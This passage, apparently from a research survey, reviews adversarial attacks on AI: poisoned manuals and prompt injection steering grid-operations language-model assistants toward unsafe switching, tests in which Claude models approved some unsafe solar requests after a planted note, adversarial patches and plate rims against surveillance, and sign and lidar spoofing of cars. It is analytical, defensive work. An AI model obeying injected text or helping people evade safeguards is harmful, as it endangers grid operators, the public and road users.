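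The same study reports that an L2RPN agent's reward fell by more than 75% under attack. However, the researchers had trained this agent themselves, and it lasted only about 18 steps on average even without an attack, while the contest winners lasted hundreds. The voltage results are therefore stronger evidence that small falsehoods can mislead a competent controller.

A later paper, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), falsified voltage readings on a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. One attack lowered the controller's reward more, but another caused substantially more voltage violations, so a utility that judged the attacks by reward alone would have underestimated the second.

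### How close the agents are to control rooms

Recent research on switching agents still takes place in small simulated grids, and the agents are far from ready to run a national grid unsupervised. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses networks of 5 and 14 buses, with an opponent that cuts lines at random. In one set of 14-bus tests in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no agent facing an opponent completed an episode, and the agents survived only about 5% of the steps. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that training with an opponent lowered rewards but made them vary less between runs.

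Language models may be used in grid operations sooner, because a utility can start by letting them only answer questions. Some prototypes already do more than that. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to recommend which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five published language-model systems for grid work. Four can execute actions, and three of those have no reported explicit check on the physical consequences.

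### From a poisoned manual to a switching recommendation

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe in *SoK* how an AI assistant could mislead an operator (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). In their scenario, a transmission company buys an assistant to help with incidents and maintenance planning. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, or with an update to the model. During an incident, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator with incomplete information accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which slows the recovery. The researchers offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

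The first steps of such an attack are technically plausible. When an operator asks about an alarm, the assistant finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. A prompt injection hidden in a ticket could then lead the model to recommend opening a certain line. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injections against agents that use tools, about one in four of which succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. Training models to prioritize trusted instructions lowers the risk but does not remove it.

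A poisoned manual can mislead an AI assistant without containing any hidden instruction. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each carrying 60 megawatts with a limit of 100. If an attacker changes the limit in the manual to 130, opening one line for maintenance would look safe to the assistant, even though the other would then carry 120 megawatts and exceed its real limit. The assistant would have followed its instructions and done the arithmetic correctly. A filter for suspicious commands would find nothing, so the utility would have to check the manual against a trusted copy.

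### Tests on language models

Early tests were simple, and the attacks succeeded easily. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to pick out reports of incidents at renewable energy sites from 423 news messages. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. When the researchers added a short text to each message telling the model to answer "no", all five models missed every incident. Their accuracy was still 52%, but only because 52% of the messages did not describe an incident.

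The team also gave the models raw smart-meter data, told them to reveal only summaries, and then extracted the confidential data from all five. Neither test involved switching equipment, and a wind farm's own alarms would normally report a failure regardless of a news classifier's output.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes a newer test that is much closer to an operating decision. Three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handled requests to let solar installations export more power on a simulated 123-bus network. Some requests would have pushed the voltage above its limit, and an attacker falsified the solar installations' data to hide this. A simple script that trusted the estimate based on this data approved every unsafe request. The language models received 174 unsafe requests under these attacks and caused no violations. They usually read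 customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter, and reduced or refused the request when the readings were too high.

Xia then added a note, apparently from the company managing the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one, and Opus approved none. These failure rates are far below those of 2024, but the tests are too different to show how much the models have improved. The 2024 text ordered an answer, whereas Xia's note did not order an approval, and the models could consult independent readings. A determined attacker would also try more than one wording.

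Faulty records caused more trouble than the note. When the utility's records put a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits that make up the supply), Haiku caused violations in four of 23 unsafe requests and Sonnet in one. No unsafe request in the study would have raised the voltage more than 6.5% above normal, and the limit is 5%. That could damage equipment on a local network but is far less serious than a regional blackout. Xia also cites a simulation of a nuclear control room in which attackers, over several rounds of conversation, led teams of language models to lose critical safety functions.

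### What could stop the error

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room prototype in which each approval an operator gives the AI assistant covers one specific action and works only once. This stops the assistant from getting approval for one action and carrying out another, but it does not help if the operator approves a bad recommendation.

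A second safeguard simulates the action first and blocks it if the grid would end up in an unsafe state. Rafy tested such a check on a 14-bus grid with 500 simulated attacks, which produced 421 unsafe commands. The check blocked all of them, while a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. A random generator produced the commands, so the test does not show how easily a language model is misled. The check also depended on accurate records. When the real line limits were 20% lower than the recorded ones, it accepted 30% of unsafe actions. The altered manual in the two-line example could cause errors in both the assistant and the check if they used the same figures.

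Xia found the same weakness with false solar data. A physics check that relied on the falsified estimate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Another check started from smart-meter readings and added the voltage rise expected from the requested action. If a meter reads 4.3% above normal and the expected rise is 1.2%, the total of 5.5% exceeds the limit, even if the falsified estimate shows a lower voltage. This check approved only 3% of unsafe requests, or 20% when the attacker designed the false data to evade it. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them close to the limit.

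Tests of switching agents largely leave out human operators. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the loss of a line overloaded another within five minutes, and the grid became unstable after half an hour. An alert operator could have taken over in that time. The CSIRO scenario is less open to this objection because it includes an operator and gives reasons why they might miss the error.

Protection relays would limit some of the damage. A relay measures current or voltage at the equipment and opens a breaker when the reading passes a set limit, so a false manual does not affect it directly. But a relay would not prevent an operator from opening a healthy line. In the two-line example, a relay might disconnect the overloaded second line, which would protect that line but push its power onto others or cut off customers. In the scenario by Thapa and colleagues, the assistant could also recommend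 changing the protection settings, after which the relay would apply the wrong limit. Utilities could reduce that risk by denying the assistant access to relay settings and requiring engineers to check any change against a separate source.

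## Can people and vehicles evade AI surveillance?

Unlike most attackers of a power grid, someone passing a surveillance camera can change its input without breaking into anything. They can wear a printed shirt or a mask, or put a frame around a number plate. The same pattern that hides a burglar would also work for a protester, who may have lawful reasons to stay out of a police database.

### From detection to alert

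A typical system works in four stages, and an attack on each has a different effect.

| Stage | What the software does | What a successful attack achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a box around each person, face or vehicle | The later stages have nothing to work on, or false detections distract the operator |
| Track | Links the boxes from successive frames into one route | The system loses the person or swaps their identity with someone else's |
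| Identify | Compares a face or plate with a database | No match, or a match to the wrong person |
| Alert | Notifies an operator and stores a searchable record | A wanted person passes unnoticed, or false alerts bury the real ones |

According to Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, hiding from the detector in one frame may achieve little because the tracker can find the person again. If a tracker running at thirty frames a second keeps a lost person's route open for one second, a pattern has to hide its wearer for thirty frames in a row before the tracker closes the route. An attack that makes the tracker swap two people's identities can be much briefer and still do lasting damage, because the system then follows the wrong person with no gap in the record.

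A pattern aimed at one kind of detector may do nothing against another. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector would not help against a police camera that searches for faces directly. Even when a pattern works, the camera keeps recording, so an officer who knows where and when to look can still watch the footage. The wearer avoids only the automatic alert and the database entry that would let police find the footage by searching.

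### Printed glasses, patches and shirts

In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles to defeat face detection, but he now warns that they no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. Researchers later used a computer to find patterns that exploit a particular model.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames to fool face-recognition models whose inner workings they knew in full. One model identified a male researcher wearing the glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images, but identified another researcher as the actor Clive Owen in only about 16%. The team took the pictures in a windowless room to keep the lighting steady.

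In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) targeted the detection of whole bodies rather than faces. They designed a square patch to hide a person from YOLOv2, a widely used detector. When they added the patch digitally to photographs, YOLOv2 found only about a quarter of the people it had found before, compared with about 87% when they added a patch of random noise. They also printed the patch and showed on video that it could work, but reported no success rate for the printed version.

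Adversarial patterns are harder to use on cloth than on cardboard because cloth folds. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020) simulated the wrinkles while computing the pattern. The shirt hid people from the YOLOv2 detector in 74% of digital tests and 57% of tests with real wearers.

Patches and shirts like these work by pushing the detector's confidence score below its threshold. If *c*(*x*, *p*) is the confidence that the detector gives to a person in image *x* wearing pattern *p*, the designer looks for the *p* that minimizes the average of *c* over many images. Assodigitale reports an example in which a person in an ordinary T-shirt scored 0.89 and the threshold was 0.25. A pattern that lowered the score to 0.30 would not have hidden the wearer, but one that lowered it to 0.24 would have.

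A detector bases its score on edges, contrasts and textures that it has learned to associate with people. A computed pattern triggers responses in the network that are strong enough to outweigh the signal from the wearer's body. The pattern doesn't need to resemble anything, so many of these designs look like smeared paintings.

### Distance, video and unfamiliar models

The newest patches disrupt other steps of detection as well as the score. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each person and then discards the duplicates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that also moves the boxes off the person and interferes with the removal of duplicates. The study measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or makes false detections, and set each detector's result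 without a patch at 100%. On one set of photographs, the patch reduced average precision to 7% for YOLOv9 and 28% for Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, compared with 16% and 39% for the 2019 method.

For those figures, the researchers trained each patch on the detector they then attacked. Someone walking past a shop usually doesn't know which model the camera uses, so they need a patch that also works on models it wasn't trained on. Yan and colleagues tried every pairing of eight detectors, and average precision stayed below 45% in all of them. Their text and table are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was the target, so it is unclear which detectors best resist patches trained on others. All eight are published models, and seven belong to the YOLO family. A camera maker that trained a different model on its own footage might get different results.

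The physical tests were much narrower. Volunteers wore a 24-centimetre printed patch at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as typical of far-range surveillance, but cameras on street poles are usually much further away.

Distance matters because the patch covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a scene 3 metres wide at a distance of 1.5 metres, and 30 metres wide at 15 metres. If the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, the patch is about 51 pixels wide at the shorter distance and 5 at the longer one, where most of its pattern is lost. The person also covers fewer pixels, but the detector may have learned from many small, distant figures.

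Printing also changes colours, sunlight washes them out, and an arm or a bag can cover part of a shirt. Designers compensate by computing the pattern over thousands of brightened, rotated and blurred images. Even so, Dela Cruz and colleagues write that success with one camera at one distance does not support strong claims about real use.

### Infrared cameras

Many cameras that work at night register heat instead of visible light. Printed ink has almost no effect on them, so researchers have had to change how warm a person looks. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) cites work on a board of small bulbs (2021), clothing (2022) and wearable hot and cold blocks (2023). In recorded video, the board of bulbs lowered a thermal detector's average precision by 34%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15%, so nearly half of the effect came from covering part of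 the body.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) continues this work with 3D modelling. Dela Cruz and colleagues also describe clothing that targets visible and thermal cameras together. It takes effect only when the wearer heats it, so a security team that tested it with the heating off would find nothing wrong.

Using both visible and thermal cameras still makes evasion harder, because one garment has to fool two sensors that detect different kinds of radiation. If a person shows up clearly on the thermal camera but not on the visible one, the system can treat the mismatch as a warning.

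### Fakes, injected video and misleading text

People can also fool face recognition without computing a pattern, by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. These are called presentation attacks. NIST (2023) tested 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of presentation attack. Some algorithms detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. Developers submitted the algorithms, so the results are closer to commercial practice than most research on printed patches. The test covered only software that uses ordinary images, and a system with a depth sensor may do better against a flat photograph.

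Software that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a screen may find nothing in an injection attack, because nobody has held anything up to the camera. The NIST error rates are for fakes shown to a camera, so they don't apply to injected video.

Injection is easiest when the attacker owns the camera, as in an identity check on a phone. Someone walking past a street camera doesn't control its cable or network and would have to hack the system first. Operators can make injection harder by having the camera sign its video cryptographically, so that the server rejects footage from any other source.

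Vision-language models give people on camera another way to interfere with surveillance. ITEA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from a European research project on security monitoring, describes a system called LAVAD that needs no training on surveillance footage. One model captions the video, and a language model uses the captions to detect unusual events. On a standard set of crime videos, LAVAD scored 80 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100.

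Writing in the scene can influence those captions. If two people fight beside a sign that says "film set", the first model might describe the fight as staged, and the second might then rate it as harmless. This would be an evasion attack on the model's interpretation of the scene. If the sign instead told the model to ignore the fight and the model did so, the attack would be prompt injection. A human guard might also believe the film-set sign, but would be unlikely to obey a sign that said to ignore the fight.

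OpenAI researchers demonstrated the underlying weakness in 2021 with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP recognised a Granny Smith apple with 86% confidence, but when the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The example was one still image with a large label, so it is weak evidence of how a small sign would affect detection in a moving video. But VadCLIP, another surveillance detector described in the ITEA report, is built on CLIP and leaves the original model unchanged, so it could have the same weakness. ITEA also says that testing against prompt injection and sensor spoofing has lagged behind progress in the models.

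### Tests on commercial cameras

In the best-known recent demonstration against a commercial camera, Bill Swearingen, who runs the noRecognition project, drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a high-contrast pattern past a Flock camera. He did this on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Assodigitale, the project said that the car caused no alert, although the system kept the video. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that this was one test on one camera and that the project has released neither the raw logs nor an independent audit, so outsiders can't rule out that the camera missed the car for some other reason.

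The project has published more data from simulations, reporting 31.7 million trials against eleven targets, including Flock plate readers, Axon police body cameras and a detector that it extracted from a real surveillance camera. Its best pattern against the extracted detector went undetected in 148 of 240 cases (62%), compared with 90% for a pattern tested on the research model YOLOv5. The project simulated the printing and filming, and had full access to the models. A real camera would also get several chances to detect a person walking by.

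No single pattern has beaten all eleven targets. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating one model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for a pattern that works on many. He has a financial interest in the results because he sells clothing with these patterns and raised more than $40,000 through crowdfunding.

Commercial products can also defeat one sensor but not others. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* describes a test of glasses whose lenses reflect infrared light. The wearer couldn't unlock an iPhone with Face ID, which uses infrared, but was still identified from an ordinary daylight photograph. Failing to unlock a phone is also much easier than avoiding a watchlist match, because a phone stays locked when a match is uncertain, while a police camera can save the image and try again on the next frame.

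Public evidence shows that computed patterns work on research models, sometimes very well, and that at least one detector from a real camera has the same weakness in simulation. It doesn't show that a person can rely on a patterned shirt to get past a commercial system in the street. The evidence for presentation attacks is stronger because NIST tested developers' own software. The lack of tests on commercial systems is little reassurance to operators, because camera makers rarely release their models and some researchers deliberately avoid attacking products in service.

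### Number plates

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked one open-source plate reader with a printed rim that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. Like some other researchers, they chose not to test commercial systems. They had full access to the model and designed each rim for a single car and plate. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software, which suggests that an attacker with access to the model no longer needs much technical skill.

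The team photographed the car from distances of up to about 15 metres, in four kinds of light. The rim cut correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. When the researchers added the same design to photographs digitally, the reduction was 73%, so about a third of the effect was lost in the physical test. Earlier papers reported digital success rates of 85% to 97% for attacks on plate readers. One of those attacks also used a rim, but it was tested physically on only one image.

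At night with a camera flash, the rim instead raised the number of correct readings by 35%. Number plates reflect light strongly, so the flash made the plate stand out. The researchers think the rim then helped the software find it. They did not test infrared cameras.

A second rim was designed to make the software read a particular wrong number, which differed from the real one by two characters. It worked in 14% of images. A plate reader could often correct an error that rare by comparing several images of each passing car and using the most common reading. But a successful attack would do more harm than a failed reading, because it would place someone else's car at the scene.

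Others have tried to defeat plate readers but haven't published comparable figures. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*, the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan developed a pattern for number plates that makes models misread or fail to find the plate, while people can still read it. In 2019 the designer Kate Rose made clothing covered in images of number plates so that plate readers would log false entries as the wearer walked by, though this doesn't hide anyone's car.

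### Florida's law on obscured plates

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made knowingly altering or obscuring a licence plate a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail, from 1 October 2025. It had previously been a traffic infraction.

It also created offences for a "license plate obscuring device". Buying or possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanour, and making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail. Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes devices that flip a plate out of sight or switch between several plates. These work against any camera and require no knowledge of AI.

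Florida's wording could also cover adversarial patterns. It bars drivers from attaching material "onto or around" a plate if the material interferes with the "detectability" of any detail or with the ability to record it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas because it sits entirely outside the plate. That argument would be weaker in Florida, where the law also covers the area around the plate. A defendant might reply that the camera recorded the plate perfectly and only the software misread it. That could answer the part about recording, but the rim does seem to reduce "detectability".

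It is less clear whether these provisions cover a pattern over the whole car, like Swearingen's. Most of the pattern is nowhere near the plate, but prosecutors could try to treat it as an obscuring device if it stops the system from detecting the plate. The provisions wouldn't cover a shirt, because it isn't installed on a vehicle. Officials quoted in WOGX's *New Florida license plate law* said they would focus on "intentional alterations, blocked characters, and unreadable plates", so a pattern that leaves the plate readable to a police officer may attract little attention.

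Czech law is less strict, according to Centrum.cz. It doesn't directly ban wrapping a car in such a pattern, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days and keep the plate readable.

### Security failure or self-defence

Police see evasion as a way to escape a tool that helps solve crimes. According to Police1's *Why cities are rethinking ALPRs*, Dallas police told their city council that license plate readers had helped solve 14 murder cases so far that year. *Automatic License Plate Readers*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the best available evidence supports the claim that the readers reduce crime. It favors limits on access and data retention, with criminal penalties for misuse, over a ban on the cameras. On this view, people who object to surveillance should try to change the rules that govern it, because patterns that hide protesters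 from cameras can also hide kidnappers.

Critics reply that nobody asked the people being watched. Swearingen says he began his project after feeling uneasy about attending a protest in a town full of cameras. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) treats the new penalties as a way to enforce surveillance. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has also called the growth of plate readers "out of control". The state's transport department has since suspended approvals for plate readers on state roads and given local agencies 30 days to remove existing ones, but drivers still face penalties for obscuring their plates.

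The security argument is strongest for number plates, because the law already requires drivers to display them and other road users rely on them after a crash. It is weaker for clothing, because most places do not generally require people to be recognisable to a machine. Adversarial clothing also poses a limited practical threat for now, since a criminal can already wear a mask or steal a plate, and either is more reliable than a pattern that may fail when the camera maker updates its model.

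Impersonation is different because it moves the risk to someone else. A driver whose rim produces another person's number could send police to an innocent household. People can consistently defend a right to avoid surveillance and oppose impersonation.

Rose and Swearingen also disagree about the purpose of evasion research. Rose compares her clothing to reporting a flaw in a phone, and in The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* she asks people who consider plate readers critical to find better ways to verify the readings. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera operators can't use them to retrain their models. Rose's approach could make the cameras harder to fool, including for the people who buy her clothes. Swearingen's approach protects his customers for longer but leaves operators with a weakness they can't test or fix.

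## Do attacks on vehicle perception work on cars in service?

An altered road sign has to mislead a car for most of the car's approach, while the sign's size and angle keep changing in the camera's view. Researchers disagreed in 2017 about whether any pattern could do this, and several years passed before a team tested the published attacks on a range of production cars.

### The stop-sign dispute

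Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that the danger to moving cars was small. They cropped stop signs out of 100 photographs, altered the cropped images with three standard methods so that the YOLO detector would miss the signs, and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away.

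With the most effective attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at half a metre. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference. The patterns were too fine for the camera to pick up from that distance.

Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the software mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They reasoned that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

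The experiment had two weaknesses. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. The three methods also altered each image for a single view and did nothing to keep the pattern effective at other distances. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could design a pattern that works at many distances.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented such a design the same month. They collected images of a stop sign from many distances and angles and looked for one change *δ* that worked across all of them. In simplified form, they minimised:

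*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + *N*(*δ*) + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*·*δ*)), *t*)

The last term, which matters most, averages *J* over all the images *x*ᵢ. *J* is small when the classifier *f* gives the wrong label *t*, so the averaging favours a change that works from every view. *T*ᵢ turns and scales the change to match each view. The mask *M* confines it to chosen patches of the sign, which the team shaped to look like graffiti. *N* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and *λ* controls how strongly the method favours small changes.

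The researchers tested the altered stop signs on two classifiers they had built themselves, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the moving tests, they drove towards it from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of the video. An attack counted as successful if the classifier read the stop sign as a particular speed limit.

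| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers forming graffiti words | American | 67% | Not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures answer the objection about distance, but the researchers had full knowledge of the classifiers and cropped the sign out of each image by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign before classifying it. When the team cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers made the American classifier identify the sign as the chosen speed limit 70% of the time, and the German one 60%.

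Lu's team focused on the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they showed that the sticker signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, two detectors that locate objects themselves. They wrote that there was no evidence that any patterns could. By December, they had made physical signs that fooled both detectors, though the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

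Eykholt's team extended their method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). One version of the attack made a detector ignore a real stop sign. Another made it detect a stop sign where there was none, using stickers that most people would overlook. So within about a year both sides had shown that physical attacks on detectors were possible, at least on research models.

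*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a different objection, that a vandal can defeat a stop sign without a computed pattern, by putting a bag over it or knocking it down. Wind knocks signs down too, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating hidden signs as a new danger, but it is weaker for false signs and overlooks how long an attack can last. Other drivers will notice a sign lying on the ground and may report it, but stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months.

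### Tests on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented. All four came from brands among the fifteen best sellers in the United States. They name five candidate models, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

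The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide signs, including the 2018 attack from Eykholt's team. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack's pattern on two public detectors and hoped that it would also work on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

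The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, regardless of how many frames the software had misread during the approach.

| Car | Function | Combinations that hid the sign |
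|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, so a driver relying on car 2 would have had no warning of the stop sign. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns moved from one model to another.

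Those earlier rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, had previously fooled an unidentified production car but failed in all ten of its combinations here. The attack from Eykholt's team had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that hid the stop sign from car 2 every time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they tested one model from each of four brands but counted every car sold by all five candidate brands. Three runs per test are also few, since an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all three in 42% of tests (0.75³). A person was driving throughout, so the study measured what the car displayed, not whether a car drove through a junction.

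### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. They call this spatial memorisation. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

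To hide a sign from a car like this, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames on the way to the sign, one detection is enough for the car to store it, and the frames are independent. If *p* is the chance of hiding the sign in one frame and *q* the chance of making a false sign appear in one frame, then over the whole approach:

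chance of hiding the sign = *p*²⁰

chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰

An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames has only a 36% chance of hiding it in every frame, while an attack that produces a false sign in 5% of frames has a 64% chance of producing one in at least one frame.

A carmaker could require more than one detection before the car stores a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide as well as making false ones harder to plant. With a minimum of three detections in the same example, the false sign works only 8% of the time, while hiding the real one works 92% of the time. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues suggested is stricter still, so the car would almost never accept the false sign and would almost always miss the real one.

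Real frames are not independent, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into longer stretches. If the car can detect a sign from a distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store what it detects, it gets about *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign. They multiply the attack's success rates over those stretches, whereas earlier papers averaged them. An attack that always failed in the first half of the approach and always succeeded in the second would average 50%, but it would never hide a real sign from a car with this kind of memory, and it would always produce a false one.

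Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks this way, using research models the attacker knew in full. The rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. One of the original papers had proposed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack, and the hiding attack had looked about three times as effective when measured frame by frame. With memory taken into account, the false-sign attack succeeded 88% of the time and the hiding attack 45%. On models the attacker didn't know, the false-sign attack succeeded 64% of the time and the hiding attack 12%.

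The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, which are harder to carry out on a car that keeps detected signs in memory. They did not cover false signs, such as a stop sign that could make a car brake in traffic or a speed limit that could make it go too fast past a school. An earlier study claimed success with false signs on one Tesla model, but the low rate of 6.67% does not show how other cars would respond to false signs.

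Memory doesn't fully explain the results either. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, and car 2, the only car fooled, had it.

The low test speed probably also helped the cars. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but only a little over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs a second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph and 2 at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach 25% of the time at the lower speed and 81% of the time at the higher one. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore do better on an ordinary road. On the other hand, a permanent stop sign might already be on the car's map if the map is good, which was not possible for the temporary signs on the roof.

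### Laser attacks on newer sensors

Robotaxis usually carry lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the reflection from a pedestrian 20 metres away returns after about 133 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the sensor may record an object 10 metres away instead. An attacker can also move the points recorded from a real object so that the software no longer detects it.

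Most early experiments used the same lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires its pulses in a predictable pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars, including newer ones. With better equipment, they could inject more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which an attacker could reliably draw a chosen shape, such as a car. Much of the earlier research had assumed this was possible on lidars in general.

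Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and some also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the pulses a pattern so that the lidar can recognise its own reflections. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Random timing defeats attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse, but not attacks that send a rapid stream of pulses, which need no prediction. With such a stream, researchers could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars.

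Newer lidars have made it harder to create convincing false objects, but attackers can still hide real ones. By contrast, a car that remembers road signs is easier to fool with a false sign than by hiding a real one.

### Lidar attacks at driving speed

These experiments took place at short range, and no earlier attack had worked on a vehicle moving faster than about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a February 2025 conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a roadside device that follows an approaching car and keeps its laser pointed at the lidar on the roof. The researchers tested it on a private road at up to 60 km/h, with the car starting about 110 metres away. They tried to hide a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety.

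The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars, each with its own detection software. "Found" is how often the software detected the pedestrian when there was no attack, and "hidden" is the success rate of the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar A: found | Lidar A: hidden | Lidar B, with fingerprinting: found | Lidar B: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
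| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

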